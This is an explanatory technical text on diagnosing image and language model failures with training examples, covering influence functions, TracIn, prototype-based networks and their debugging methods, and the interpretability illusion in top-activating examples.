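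The gradient of the loss at a point is $x(\hat\theta x - y)$. It is 6.429 at the third training point and −5.143 at the test point. The Hessian is a single number, the average of $x^2$, which is 14/3 or 4.667. The estimated effect of removing the third point is therefore

$$\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{(-5.143) \times 6.429}{4.667} = -2.36$$

Refitting the model without the third point gives $\theta = 1$ and a test loss of zero, so the real change is −3.31. The table shows the same calculations for all three points, with TracIn scores for a run with a step size of 0.01 and checkpoints at $\theta = -0.1$ and $\theta = -0.2$.

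| Training point | Distance from the test input | Estimated change in test loss if removed | Real change after refitting | TracIn score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | +0.47 | +0.53 | +0.11 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | +1.89 | +3.17 | +0.42 |
| (3, −3) | 1 | −2.36 | −3.31 | −0.70 |

The nearest neighbour is the second point, which is identical to the test point. It does no harm, since removing it would nearly double the test loss. The other two points are equally far from the test input, so a neighbour search cannot distinguish the helpful one from the one that caused the error. Both influence methods rank the faulty point last.

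The estimate of −2.36 is closer to the true value than it would otherwise be because two errors partly cancel. First, the formula gives a shift in $\theta$ of 0.46 when the third point is removed, but refitting gives 1.29. The formula underestimates the shift because its Hessian still includes the removed point, which contributes 9 of the 14 units. Second, the formula overestimates how much a given shift changes the test loss, because it treats the loss as a straight line although it flattens out as $\theta$ approaches 1. In a training set of thousands, one example usually has much less influence, so both errors shrink.

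With a single weight, the Hessian only rescales the scores, so TracIn and the influence function rank the points nearly the same way. In a network with millions of weights, the two rankings can differ considerably.

### Finding planted faults

Koh and Liang tested influence functions on a fault caused by missing data. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 20,000 patients with 127 features each. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. They deleted 20 of the 21 children who had not returned, so three of the remaining four had. The model then misclassified many children in the test set.

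The usual check for unusually large weights did not reveal the fault, because 14 of the 127 properties had a larger weight than the one for being a child. Koh and Liang then picked one misclassified child at random and computed the influence of every training patient on that prediction. The four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The three who had returned to hospital contributed to the error, while the fourth counteracted it. Koh and Liang also estimated the effect of changing individual properties of a training patient, and found that the "child" property contributed much of this influence.

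All four records were correct. The error occurred because the other 20 children were missing from the training data, and no method that scores existing training examples can identify missing ones. An engineer would have to notice that the most influential patients were all children and that there were only four of them.

Koh and Liang tested whether influence estimates could help find wrong labels. They took 4,147 training emails labelled as spam or not spam and flipped the labels of a random 10 percent. They then ranked each email by its influence on its own loss, reasoning that the other emails would do little to help the model fit a mislabelled one. Checking emails in this order fixed the flipped labels faster than checking them in random order or starting with those that had the highest training loss. This held over 40 repetitions with different flipped labels.

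Pruthi and colleagues ran a harder version of this test on CIFAR-10 with a deep network, ResNet-56. They changed 10 percent of the labels to the wrong class given the highest probability by a network trained on the correct labels, and test accuracy fell from 93.4 to 87.0 percent. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained over 80 percent of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50 percent for influence functions and about 20 percent for a random fifth of the data. To keep the computation manageable, they applied both methods to the network's last layer only.

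TracIn's use of earlier checkpoints may explain part of its lead. The network's final predictions matched 99.6 percent of its training labels, so it had memorized nearly all of the wrong ones. Once a network fits a wrong label almost perfectly, the loss and gradient on that example are close to zero, so the example appears to have little influence when measured at the final weights.

These tests of wrong labels show that the methods can help to clean a dataset, which is easier than starting from a failed input and explaining, for example, why a husky was classified as a wolf. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) also warn that results on planted faults may not carry over to real ones. They planted a subtler fault in a set of film reviews by deleting every negative review that contained the word "movie". The model trained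 on the remaining reviews was right only 47.5 percent of the time on test reviews with that word, no better than guessing. A search for wrong labels would not find this fault, because all the remaining reviews had their original labels.

### Agreement with retraining

Koh and Liang checked their estimates against leave-one-out retraining. The two matched closely for logistic regression on handwritten digits. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 weights, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential training images (1 would be perfect agreement).

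In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found that the estimated ranking of training examples often matched the ranking after retraining poorly in larger networks. For a tiny network trained on the Iris flower dataset, the rank correlation between the two was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network's layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. For the digit image with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.87 in a small convolutional network and 0.22 in ResNet-50. On ImageNet, the correlations for two randomly chosen test images were below 0.15.

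The low correlation on ImageNet does not show whether the influence estimates were wrong, because the retraining was unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the network for two more passes without removing any images, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679. A change that large can easily hide the effect of deleting one image out of 1.2 million.

Two other results are more encouraging for diagnosis. In the small convolutional network, the estimates were much better for the most influential training images, which an engineer would mainly look at, than for lower-ranked ones. On CIFAR-10 with weight decay, the rank correlation for the test image with the highest loss was at least as good as that for an image with a middling loss in all five networks. This is relevant because failed inputs tend to have high losses, but the evidence is weak because it includes only one test image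 of each kind per network.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that leave-one-out retraining is the wrong standard. They traced the mismatch to five sources:

- Retraining usually starts from random weights, while the formula starts from the trained ones, and a network can settle in many different minima.
- Damping keeps the estimated weights close to the trained ones.
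- Most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so retraining also measures the effect of training for longer.
- The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- Software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

The starting point, damping and unfinished training accounted for most of the gap in every task they tried. Bae and colleagues regard these as differences in what the two procedures measure. They argue that an influence function closely approximates another quantity, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). With $\theta^s$ for the trained weights, the PBRF for removing an example $z$ consists of the weights that minimize

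$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(f_\theta(x_i), f_{\theta^s}(x_i)\big) - \frac{1}{n} L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2$$

The first term, where $D$ measures the difference between two outputs, penalizes any change in the network's answers to the training examples. The second rewards a higher loss on $z$, and the third keeps the weights near their current values. Together, they make the network unlearn $z$ while changing as little else as possible.

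Bae and colleagues deleted 20 randomly chosen training images, one at a time, from a set of handwritten digits. They compared the estimated changes in test loss with three other calculations, and the table gives the correlations.

| Network | Retraining from the original starting weights | Further training from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, no convolutions | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
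| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The last column supports their case, although the rank correlations with the PBRF were lower for some networks, down to 0.52 for LeNet. The two retraining columns probably make influence functions look worse than they are in practice. Deleting a random image hardly changes a network, so most of what retraining measured would have been noise. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) still described the reason for the fragility as unclear in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*.

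Bae and colleagues argue convincingly for using the estimates to list suspect examples, since an example that pulls the current network towards its error is worth inspecting. But they no longer claim that the estimates predict the result of retraining, which matters most to an engineer who plans to repair the network by deleting images and training again. A high correlation with the PBRF does not predict how the new network will behave. The estimates also get worse as the engineer removes more examples at once, because the linear approximation fails and the network is more likely to settle in a different minimum. Most repairs change many examples, so the retraining test is still necessary.

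### Outliers at the top of every list

Another objection is that the same few training examples often get high influence scores whatever the test input. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) attributes this observation to Barshan and colleagues, who found that these examples are often outliers or have wrong labels. This happens because both methods multiply by the training example's gradient. An example that the network fits badly has a large gradient, which raises its score for nearly every input. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) repeats an earlier warning that TracIn overestimates the influence of such outliers.

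Pruthi and colleagues ran into this problem on ImageNet and removed all misclassified training images from their lists, which made the lists easier to read. For a photograph of a microphone that the network classified as a Band-Aid, the most helpful training images showed microphones of a different style, which suggested adding pictures more like the failed one to the training set. But the filter can also remove a mislabelled picture that the network has not memorized, and that picture may be the fault the engineer is looking for.

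A gentler remedy is to divide out the length of the gradients and keep only the angle between them:

$$S(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \frac{\nabla L(z) \cdot \nabla L(z_{\text{test}})}{\lVert \nabla L(z) \rVert\, \lVert \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}) \rVert}$$

Researchers call this measure grad-cos. It is the cosine from the neighbour search, applied to gradients instead of feature vectors. It stops outliers from dominating, but it also discards information. In the three-point example, every point would score +1 or −1, so the scores would no longer show that the second point helps more than the first.

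An engineer can keep the gradient lengths and still recognize the outliers by computing the same ranking for some correctly classified inputs. A training picture at the top of every ranking may well be mislabeled and need correction, but it explains little about why the network misclassified this husky. A picture that ranks high only for the misclassified huskies is more likely to have caused the errors.

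### Tests of whether the examples make sense

Hanawa and colleagues proposed three minimum requirements for methods that explain an output by similar training examples. The ranking of examples has to change when someone replaces the network's trained weights with random ones. The top example should belong to the same class as the output it explains. If someone merges several classes into one before training, such as cats and dogs into "animal", the top example for a cat should still be a cat. According to *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, the grad-cos measure met all three requirements best.

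The class tests are doubtful measures of influence because they check whether the examples look reasonable to a person. Koh and Liang trained the top layer of an Inception network to tell dogs from fish and examined an image of a fish that it classified correctly. Some of the training images that most helped this classification were of dogs. A picture of a dog can teach a network where the boundary between the classes lies, but a method that ranked such a picture first would fail the class test. A list that passes the class tests is easier to understand, but passing is no evidence that deleting the listed examples would change the output.

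### Marking the responsible part of a training image

A list of influential images has the same weakness as a list of neighbours, in that the viewer has to guess which part of each image mattered. The method in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, which marked the dogs in the training images behind the misclassified sheep, starts from the grad-cos score of a training image. It then calculates how much that score would change if each pixel of the training image changed slightly:

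$$\text{heatmap} = \nabla_{x_{\text{train}}} S(z_{\text{train}}, z_{\text{test}})$$

Because single heatmaps are grainy, the method averages them over 50 copies of the training image with a little random noise added.

The regions that the heatmap marks in a training image depend on the test image. For a training photograph showing both a person and a dog, the heatmap marked mainly the person when the test image was a person, and the dog when it was a dog. An ordinary heatmap of the failed input could not do this because it contains no information about the training images. The researchers also masked parts of training images and retrained the network, which is the right kind of check because it tests whether the marked regions taught the network anything.

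Koh and Liang's results are still a reason for caution. They had used nearly the same calculation to attack a network trained on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish. By changing a single training image too slightly for a person to see, they made the retrained network misclassify a chosen test image, and this worked for 335 of 591 test images. An error can therefore come from a faint pattern spread over a whole training image, and a viewer who sees a heatmap over a dog may wrongly conclude that the dog's shape was responsible.

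### Choosing a few examples to show

Nobody can look through thousands of ranked examples, so most tools show the top five or ten. Schoenegger and Roth examined whether these are good examples to show, using three small language models and a set of about 86,600 training examples. They judged a selection by how well a weighted average of its gradients could reproduce the gradient of the output being investigated. Common selection methods, such as taking the highest scores, often did worse than choosing at random.

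The highest-ranked examples may explain an error poorly if they include near duplicates or outliers. Five almost identical examples add little more information than one, and an outlier may have little to do with the output. Schoenegger and Roth start from the 100 highest-ranked examples and pick a few that are both influential and representative of the rest. For the husky misclassified as a wolf, this might mean choosing one wolf in snow, one mislabelled husky and one wolf with similar markings instead of three frames from the same snowy film.

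The comparison with random choice may exaggerate the problem. The weights in the average cannot be negative and must add up to one, so a single example with a very large gradient scores badly even if that gradient points in exactly the right direction. Schoenegger and Roth also did not test whether their selections help people understand a failure better. An engineer looking for one wrong label may still prefer the plain ranking.

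### Different questions, different rankings

Influence methods often rank the same training examples differently. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that this can happen even when every calculation is exact, because an influence score depends on which behaviour the engineer measures, what change to the training example they imagine, and how they assume the network would adjust to that change. The table uses their classification.

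| Method | Measured on the failed input | Imagined change | How the network adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity | An output score | Add a push towards the example's features | One small step |
| TracIn | Loss | Give the example more weight | Small steps, added up over training |
| Influence functions | Loss | Give the example very slightly more weight | It moves to the new nearby minimum |
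| Leave-one-out | Any chosen behaviour | Remove the example | It trains again |

Li and colleagues tested this on pictures of clothing with a regularized logistic regression, which has a single minimum, so they could compute the reference values accurately. They first changed only the measured behaviour. Ranking by the raw score of the correct class gave significantly different results from ranking by the loss, and so did ranking by the margin, the gap between the score of the correct class and that of the highest-scoring other class. They then kept the loss as the measure and changed how the model adjusts. The ranking from one small training step was almost unrelated to the ranking from moving to the new minimum.

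When a network calls a husky a wolf, the loss on the label "husky" depends on the scores of all the other classes as well as "wolf". The difference between the "wolf" and "husky" scores reflects this error more directly. An engineer can use it with either TracIn or influence functions by replacing the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of that difference. Li and colleagues report that, in language models too, a measure closer to the behaviour in question can reveal relevant training examples that the loss obscures.

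An engineer who plans to fix the error by deleting ten photographs should check the ranking by retraining the network without them and comparing the results with the estimates. Agreement with another influence method would be weak support, because the two methods may share an error or measure something other than the effect of deletion.

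## Networks that decide by comparison with learned prototypes

The techniques described so far search for examples after training, and an ordinary network does not use those examples to compute its answer. Some networks compare each input with learned prototypes and compute the class scores from these comparisons. When such a network fails, the engineer can look up which comparisons produced the wrong class's score.

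### From whole images to patches

In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) built a network of this kind to classify handwritten digits. An encoder compresses the 784 pixels of a digit into a vector of 40 numbers, and a decoder can turn such a vector back into a picture. A layer between them holds 15 prototypes, each also a vector of 40 numbers. The network computes the squared distance from the digit's vector to every prototype, and each class score is a weighted sum of these distances. The simplest version has one prototype per class and assigns the digit to the class with the nearest prototype.

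If training could place the prototypes anywhere in feature space, some might decode to meaningless smudges. Two extra terms in the training loss discourage this:

$$R_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_i \lVert p_j - f(x_i) \rVert^2, \qquad R_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_j \lVert f(x_i) - p_j \rVert^2$$

Here $p_j$ is a prototype and $f(x_i)$ is the vector of a training image. The term $R_1$ keeps every prototype close to at least one training image, and $R_2$ keeps every training image close to at least one prototype. The network classified 99.22 percent of the test digits correctly.

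This design works less well for photographs. A prototype of a whole image does not tell the engineer which part of the photograph matched. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, add that the decoder fails to produce realistic pictures when the training data are natural images. Their network, ProtoPNet (short for "prototypical part network"), compares patches of the image and needs no decoder. They trained it to recognise 200 species of bird. It classifies a picture in four steps:

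1. Convolutional layers turn the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 vectors, one for each patch.
2. The network computes the distance $d$ between each prototype and every vector in the grid.
3. It converts the distances into similarities and keeps only the highest one for each prototype:

$$s = \max_{\text{patches}} \log\left(\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}\right)$$

4. It multiplies the similarities by the weights of the last layer and adds them up to get a score for each class.

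The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the similarity finite when a patch matches a prototype exactly. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2 at a distance of zero, 0.7 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 10, so distant patches have very little effect.

Each species has ten prototypes, which start training with a weight of 1 for their own species and −0.5 for every other. In one picture of a clay-coloured sparrow, the best match for a prototype of that species' head scored 3.954, while the best match for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet was about as accurate as comparable networks without prototypes.

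### Matching each prototype to a training patch

During training, ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training images of the same class:

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in Z_j} \lVert z - p_j \rVert$$

The set $Z_j$ contains all the patch vectors from that class. After this step, the prototype is identical to the vector of one real patch, so the engineer can look at that patch to see what the prototype stands for. The boundary of the displayed patch is only approximate, because each vector in the grid usually depends on a wider area of the picture. A final round of training then adjusts the weights of the last layer.

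Two terms in ProtoPNet's loss affect which patches become prototypes. One pulls at least one patch of each training image towards a prototype of its own class. The other pushes the image's patches away from the prototypes of other classes, which discourages prototypes of things that many species share, such as sky. Neither term helps against a spurious signal that occurs in only one class. If species A is the only one that sits on branches in the training pictures, a branch satisfies both terms well as a prototype for species A.

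### A bird misclassified because of a branch

Suppose a small network distinguishes species A from species B. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and no effect on the other. The network receives a picture of a species B bird on a branch and computes these similarities, with $\varepsilon$ again at 0.0001:

| Prototype | Species | Squared distance to the nearest patch | Similarity |
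|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | A | 1 | 0.7 |
| Branch | A | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Wing | B | 0.125 | 2.2 |

Species A scores 0.7 + 2.4 = 3.1 and species B scores 2.2, so the network wrongly predicts A. If the engineer sets the weight of the branch prototype to zero, A's score falls to 0.7 and the network predicts B.

This is stronger evidence than setting a feature to zero in a neighbour search, because the calculation gives the network's actual output without the branch prototype, which is B. The engineer is less certain which property of the patch produced the match, as with a retrieved neighbour. The calculation also covers only one picture, and deleting the prototype could cause new failures on species A birds that the network used to recognise by their branches.

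### Removing confounded prototypes

Researchers call a prototype confounded if it responds to a spurious signal. In *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2022) introduced ProtoPDebug, a procedure for finding and removing such prototypes. A user looks at each prototype beside the training images that match it best, and clicks on matches that look confounded. The software cuts out the marked patches and retrains the network with an extra penalty for responding to them. One click on a prototype that responds to branches, for example, can replace outlining the branches by hand in several training images.

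Retraining is slow, however, and the user may have to repeat it several times. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid it with a method called Proto-RSet. They keep the convolutional layers and the prototypes fixed and change only the weights of the last layer. Many different sets of weights fit the training data almost equally well, and together they form what statisticians call a Rashomon set. Close to the best weights $w^*$, the training loss $\ell$ is roughly quadratic, so the acceptable weights are those for which

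$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w - w^*)^\top H (w - w^*) \leq \theta - \ell(w^*)$$

$H$ is the Hessian of the loss, as in influence functions, and $\theta$ is the highest loss that the engineer will accept. The acceptable weights fill an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. Removing prototype $j$ means choosing a point in the ellipsoid where $w_j = 0$. The software finds such a point within seconds if one exists, and otherwise warns that removing the prototype would raise the loss above $\theta$.

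When a prototype is removed, the other weights change to compensate. In one case the weight of a fairly different prototype roughly doubled, so it is worth inspecting the remaining prototypes again after each removal.

To test the method, Donnelly and colleagues pasted coloured squares onto the training pictures of 100 of the 200 bird species, using a different colour for each species. They chose a network that had clearly overfitted to the squares. They then asked lay people, whom they recruited online, to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. The 31 participants in the analysis removed an average of 80.8 prototypes and took an average of 33.6 minutes. The researchers also applied three other methods to the same choices:

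| Method | Average computing time (minutes) | Average change in validation accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Set the weights to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 |
| Set the weights to zero, then retrain the last layer | 8.4 | −0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 | +0.8 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 |

ProtoPDebug has the best average, but its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points compared with 0.7 for Proto-RSet.

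The participants' success is less impressive because they knew to look for coloured squares, which are much easier to spot than most real spurious signals. The researchers also rejected the work of another 20 people who finished the task but had found too few of the clearest cases or had removed more than two prototypes from pictures without squares. The researchers counted only 27 clearly confounded prototypes among the network's 1,509. The average participant removed three times as many, so some removals were probably mistakes or borderline cases.

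The validation pictures contained no squares, so the accuracy figures do not show whether the repair fixed the failures that squares would cause. A more direct test would be to paste one species' square onto a picture of another species and check whether the answer changes.

Donnelly and colleagues also tried Proto-RSet on a network that classifies skin lesions. Of its 21 prototypes, ten either responded to skin outside the lesion or duplicated another prototype. They removed nine of the ten, and test accuracy rose from 70.4 to 71.0 percent. Proto-RSet warned them against removing the tenth, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9 percent. They take this drop as evidence that the warning was right, but a spurious signal that also occurs in the test images could produce the same result. The warning shows that a prototype is useful on the training data, but a doctor still has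 to judge whether it is medically relevant.

### Why a removed fault can return

Retraining after a removal should help the network recover its accuracy, but it can also bring back the fault. When Donnelly and colleagues retrained the last layer, they penalised the weights of the removed prototypes without forcing them to stay at zero. If a coloured square lowers the training loss by more than the penalty raises it, the weight of its prototype grows back. The more prototypes they tried to remove in this way, the more weight the "removed" prototypes had in total.

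Even with those weights kept at zero, the network may still use the spurious signal, because it remains in the training data. Other prototypes may contain some of the same information, and if the convolutional layers also change during retraining, the network can learn new prototypes for it. In the invented example, a prototype of leaves might replace the deleted branch prototype.

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) reports this kind of replacement in a related type of network, which scores named concepts instead of patches. The network distinguished water birds from land birds, and "forest" and "tree" were among its five most important concepts for land birds. After users removed the background concepts and the network was retrained in the ordinary way, "bamboo" was among the top five.

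Their own method, CBDebug, changes the training data as well as the network. After a user has marked the confounded prototypes, it proceeds as follows:

1. It runs every training image through the network and records how strongly each marked prototype responds.
2. It gives more weight to images in which the class and these responses form an unusual combination, such as a water bird in a forest.
3. It pastes patches that match the marked prototypes into other images, mainly those with low weights, and leaves the labels unchanged.
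4. It retrains the network on the new images with the new weights.

To compute the weights, CBDebug copies the data and shuffles the class labels in the copy, which breaks any link between class and background. It then trains a small classifier to estimate the probability $\eta$ that a given combination of class and background comes from the shuffled copy. The image's weight is $\eta/(1-\eta)$. Suppose the training set has 90 water birds on water and 10 on land, and 90 land birds on land and 10 on water. Shuffling the labels gives about 50 images of each combination. A water bird on water gets a weight of 50/90, or 0.56, and a water bird on land gets 50/10, or 5. With these weights, each combination counts as 50 images, so the background no longer predicts the class.

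Enouen and Galhotra tested CBDebug on PIP-Net, a descendant of ProtoPNet, using two image collections with known spurious signals. Six people marked the prototypes. The table gives the network's accuracy on the worst group, which is the kind of image it classified least accurately (for example, water birds on land).

| Treatment | Waterbirds (%) | MetaShift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 52.4 |
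| Removal only | 74.4 | 55.0 |
| Removal, then ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 53.3 |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6 | 52.4 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 | 57.3 |

Ordinary retraining cancelled most of the small gain from removal on both collections, which is consistent with the spurious signal returning. CBDebug did better, but its results had standard deviations of 4.3 and 3.1 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The fault also remained with CBDebug, as accuracy on the worst groups was about 14 points below the average of 93.7 percent on Waterbirds and about 25 points below the average of 82.3 percent on MetaShift.

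CBDebug can only act on concepts that the user has noticed and marked. It also treats a marked concept as irrelevant to every class, so it does not directly handle a concept that is spurious for one class but a real characteristic of another.

### Patches that match without looking alike

The repairs described above assume that a person can tell from the pictures what a prototype responds to. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that this assumption can fail. A network can place two patches close together in feature space when they look different to a person, or far apart when they look the same.

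They trained ProtoPNets on the bird pictures and picked test images in which a prototype of a bird's head correctly matched the head. They then searched for small changes to the pixels that would move the match elsewhere. In one example, after changes too slight for a person to see, the head prototype matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head. The network still named the right species, so checking its answers would not have revealed the problem.

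This required specially designed noise, which an engineer would rarely meet by accident. A second experiment used ordinary JPEG compression and is more relevant to finding faults. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training images of 100 randomly chosen species and left those of the other 100 alone, as could happen if the pictures came from different sources. In compressed test images of the first 100 species, the trained networks' prototypes matched sensible parts of the birds. With the uncompressed originals, the similarities fell sharply and accuracy also fell, although the pictures looked almost the same.

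The compression had become a spurious signal that the prototypes did not reveal. An engineer would have seen one bird's head matched with another and concluded that the network was working properly. The same could happen with X-rays if each hospital's machine leaves its own faint pattern. To detect such a signal, the engineer can compress the failed image, or change its brightness or sharpness, and see which similarities to the prototypes change.

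Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered images made the matches more robust but lowered accuracy somewhat, and they do not reject prototypes in general. Their results mean that a sensible-looking match is weak evidence that a network is free of faults. A prototype that clearly shows a branch or a coloured square is still good reason to suspect a fault.

### How many prototypes fix the answer

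Another problem is that software usually displays only the most strongly matching prototypes, although all of them contribute to the scores. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, illustrate this with a network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. It has five prototypes with these weights:

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity in picture 1 | Similarity in picture 2 |
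|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The royal penguin's beak is the strongest match in both pictures. In the first picture, the royal penguin wins 115 to 47, and "because it has a royal penguin's beak" seems a good explanation. In the second, the emperor wins 137 to 115, even though the beak matches just as well.

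Soria and colleagues therefore look for explanations that guarantee the network's prediction. They fix the similarities of the displayed prototypes and allow each hidden one to take any value from zero up to the lowest displayed similarity. For every rival class, they choose the hidden values that most favour that class over the original. If the original class still scores higher than every rival, the displayed prototypes are sufficient. If not, the algorithm adds the next most similar prototype and checks again.

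Ten prototypes, the number usually shown, were seldom enough. The networks needed an average of 24.9 on a set of car pictures and 239.3 on the birds. They needed fewer than ten only on the handwritten digits, with an average of 8.8. Wrong answers, which are the ones an engineer wants to investigate, needed more prototypes than correct ones (140.6 compared with 12.3 for the cars, and 352.0 compared with 217.0 for the birds).

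But the requirement is stricter than most diagnoses need, because it covers every combination of hidden similarities within the limits, including those no real photograph would produce. An engineer who wants to know why a picture was classified as species A rather than species B can use the actual similarities. If each prototype counts only towards its own species, as in the memory-saving version of Proto-RSet, the difference between the two scores depends only on the prototypes of those two species. With ten prototypes per species, a person can check all 20 numbers. The objection is therefore more serious for displays that show only the top few matches than for diagnosis from the full calculation.

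### Networks that cite training examples

A prototype network has only a limited number of prototypes, which may not include the training image that caused a failure. In *Provenance Networks*, Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2025) instead train networks to identify individual training images. They give the network one output for each training image and train it to pick the output that matches the image it is shown. The highest outputs for a new image then indicate which training images it most resembles.

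The simplest version has no separate class scores. It outputs the number of a training image, and that image's label is its answer. When trained purely to memorise handwritten digits, the network identified every training image correctly but gave the right class for only 84.6 percent of test images. When Kayyam and colleagues replaced the correct number half of the time with that of another image from the same class, test accuracy rose to 98.8 percent, but the network identified only 49.6 percent of the training images.

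A version with two branches largely avoids this trade-off. Both branches share the same early layers, but one predicts the class and the other identifies a training image within that class. On the digits, the first branch predicted the class correctly 99.08 percent of the time, and the second identified 98.16 percent of the training images.

The two-branch version loses ProtoPNet's main advantage, because the class branch does not use the cited images to compute its answer. Kayyam and colleagues describe the image with the highest output as the one most likely to have contributed to the prediction. But the second branch learns only to recognise images, so its citations are closer to a learned nearest-neighbour search than to an estimate of influence.

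The second branch may also help to find unusual or mislabelled training images. Kayyam and colleagues ranked the images by entropy, which is low when a few outputs dominate and high when many are active. They report that unusual images have low entropy, but explain this by saying that such images activate many outputs, which would make the entropy high. Until someone resolves this contradiction, an engineer would need to inspect both ends of the ranking.

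The greatest practical limit is size, because every training image needs its own output. In the single-branch network for 60,000 digits, the last layer has 122.9 million of the roughly 129 million weights. For ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, that layer would need about 2.5 billion weights. Numbering the images separately within each class reduces the number of outputs, because classes can share them.

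Using fewer training images also shrinks the branch that names images. With 30 percent of the digits, that branch was 70 percent smaller and the class branch still reached 98.87 percent accuracy, but the first image named had the right class only 79.72 percent of the time. For larger collections, Kayyam and colleagues suggest covering only selected images, such as typical ones or ones that someone has checked. This could make the method miss a fault caused by a wrong label, because a mislabelled husky is unlikely to be among the checked images, and the network could then never name it.

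## Showing by examples which internal features went wrong

Prototype networks need a special design, but engineers can also use examples to study an ordinary network. The examples can help them see what an internal feature responds to and whether that feature behaved differently when the network failed.

### Top-activating examples

Each number in a feature vector is the activation of one unit, or neuron, and measures how strongly that unit responds to the input. An engineer can find out what a unit detects in four steps:

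1. Run every input in a dataset through the network and record the unit's activation.
2. Sort the inputs from the highest activation to the lowest.
3. Look at the first few, usually five to ten. These are the top-activating examples.
4. Guess which property they share.

An engineer who names a unit after what its top ten photographs show may pick the wrong feature, because the photographs may have several in common, such as snow, a blue sky and a row of pines. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the top photographs all contain sky, water and ground, and uses heatmaps to show that the unit responds to the ground. In ResNet-50, the value of each unit in the last hidden layer is the average of a small grid of values, one for each region of the picture. Enlarging this grid to the size of the photograph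 gives a heatmap of where the response came from.

Heatmaps do not always show clearly which feature a unit detects. For one unit, they marked a monkey's body in one picture, its tail in another and its face in a third. The researchers then used what they call a feature attack, changing the photographs' pixels to raise the unit's activation as far as possible. This made the limbs and tail more prominent, so the unit probably detected those. The method needs a robust network, one whose training included deliberately altered images, because in ordinary networks the changes usually look like noise.

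Singla and colleagues showed the photographs, heatmaps and feature attacks for 1,200 units to 312 people recruited online. For more than 800 units, the average ratings for ease of description and for confidence were both above 3. Participants found heatmaps most useful in 43 percent of the answers, feature attacks in 18 percent and both together in 32 percent. The confidence ratings do not measure accuracy, and the descriptions could not be checked because nobody knew the correct ones for these units.

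### The interpretability illusion

A convincing set of top examples can still be misleading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early language model from Google. They ranked text by how strongly it activated neuron 221, one of the 768 numbers BERT uses to represent a sentence. Among questions from the website Quora, the top ones asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described historical events, and those from novels described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have been fairly confident about what the neuron represented.

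They then tested how common this was. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

A random direction is an arbitrary weighted sum of the 768 numbers. There is no particular reason to expect the network to use such a sum, yet the sentences with the highest values on random directions had patterns as often as those with the highest values on real neurons. So a clear pattern is weak evidence that a feature plays any part in the network's answers. The patterns also varied with the data, and neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across four collections of sentences.

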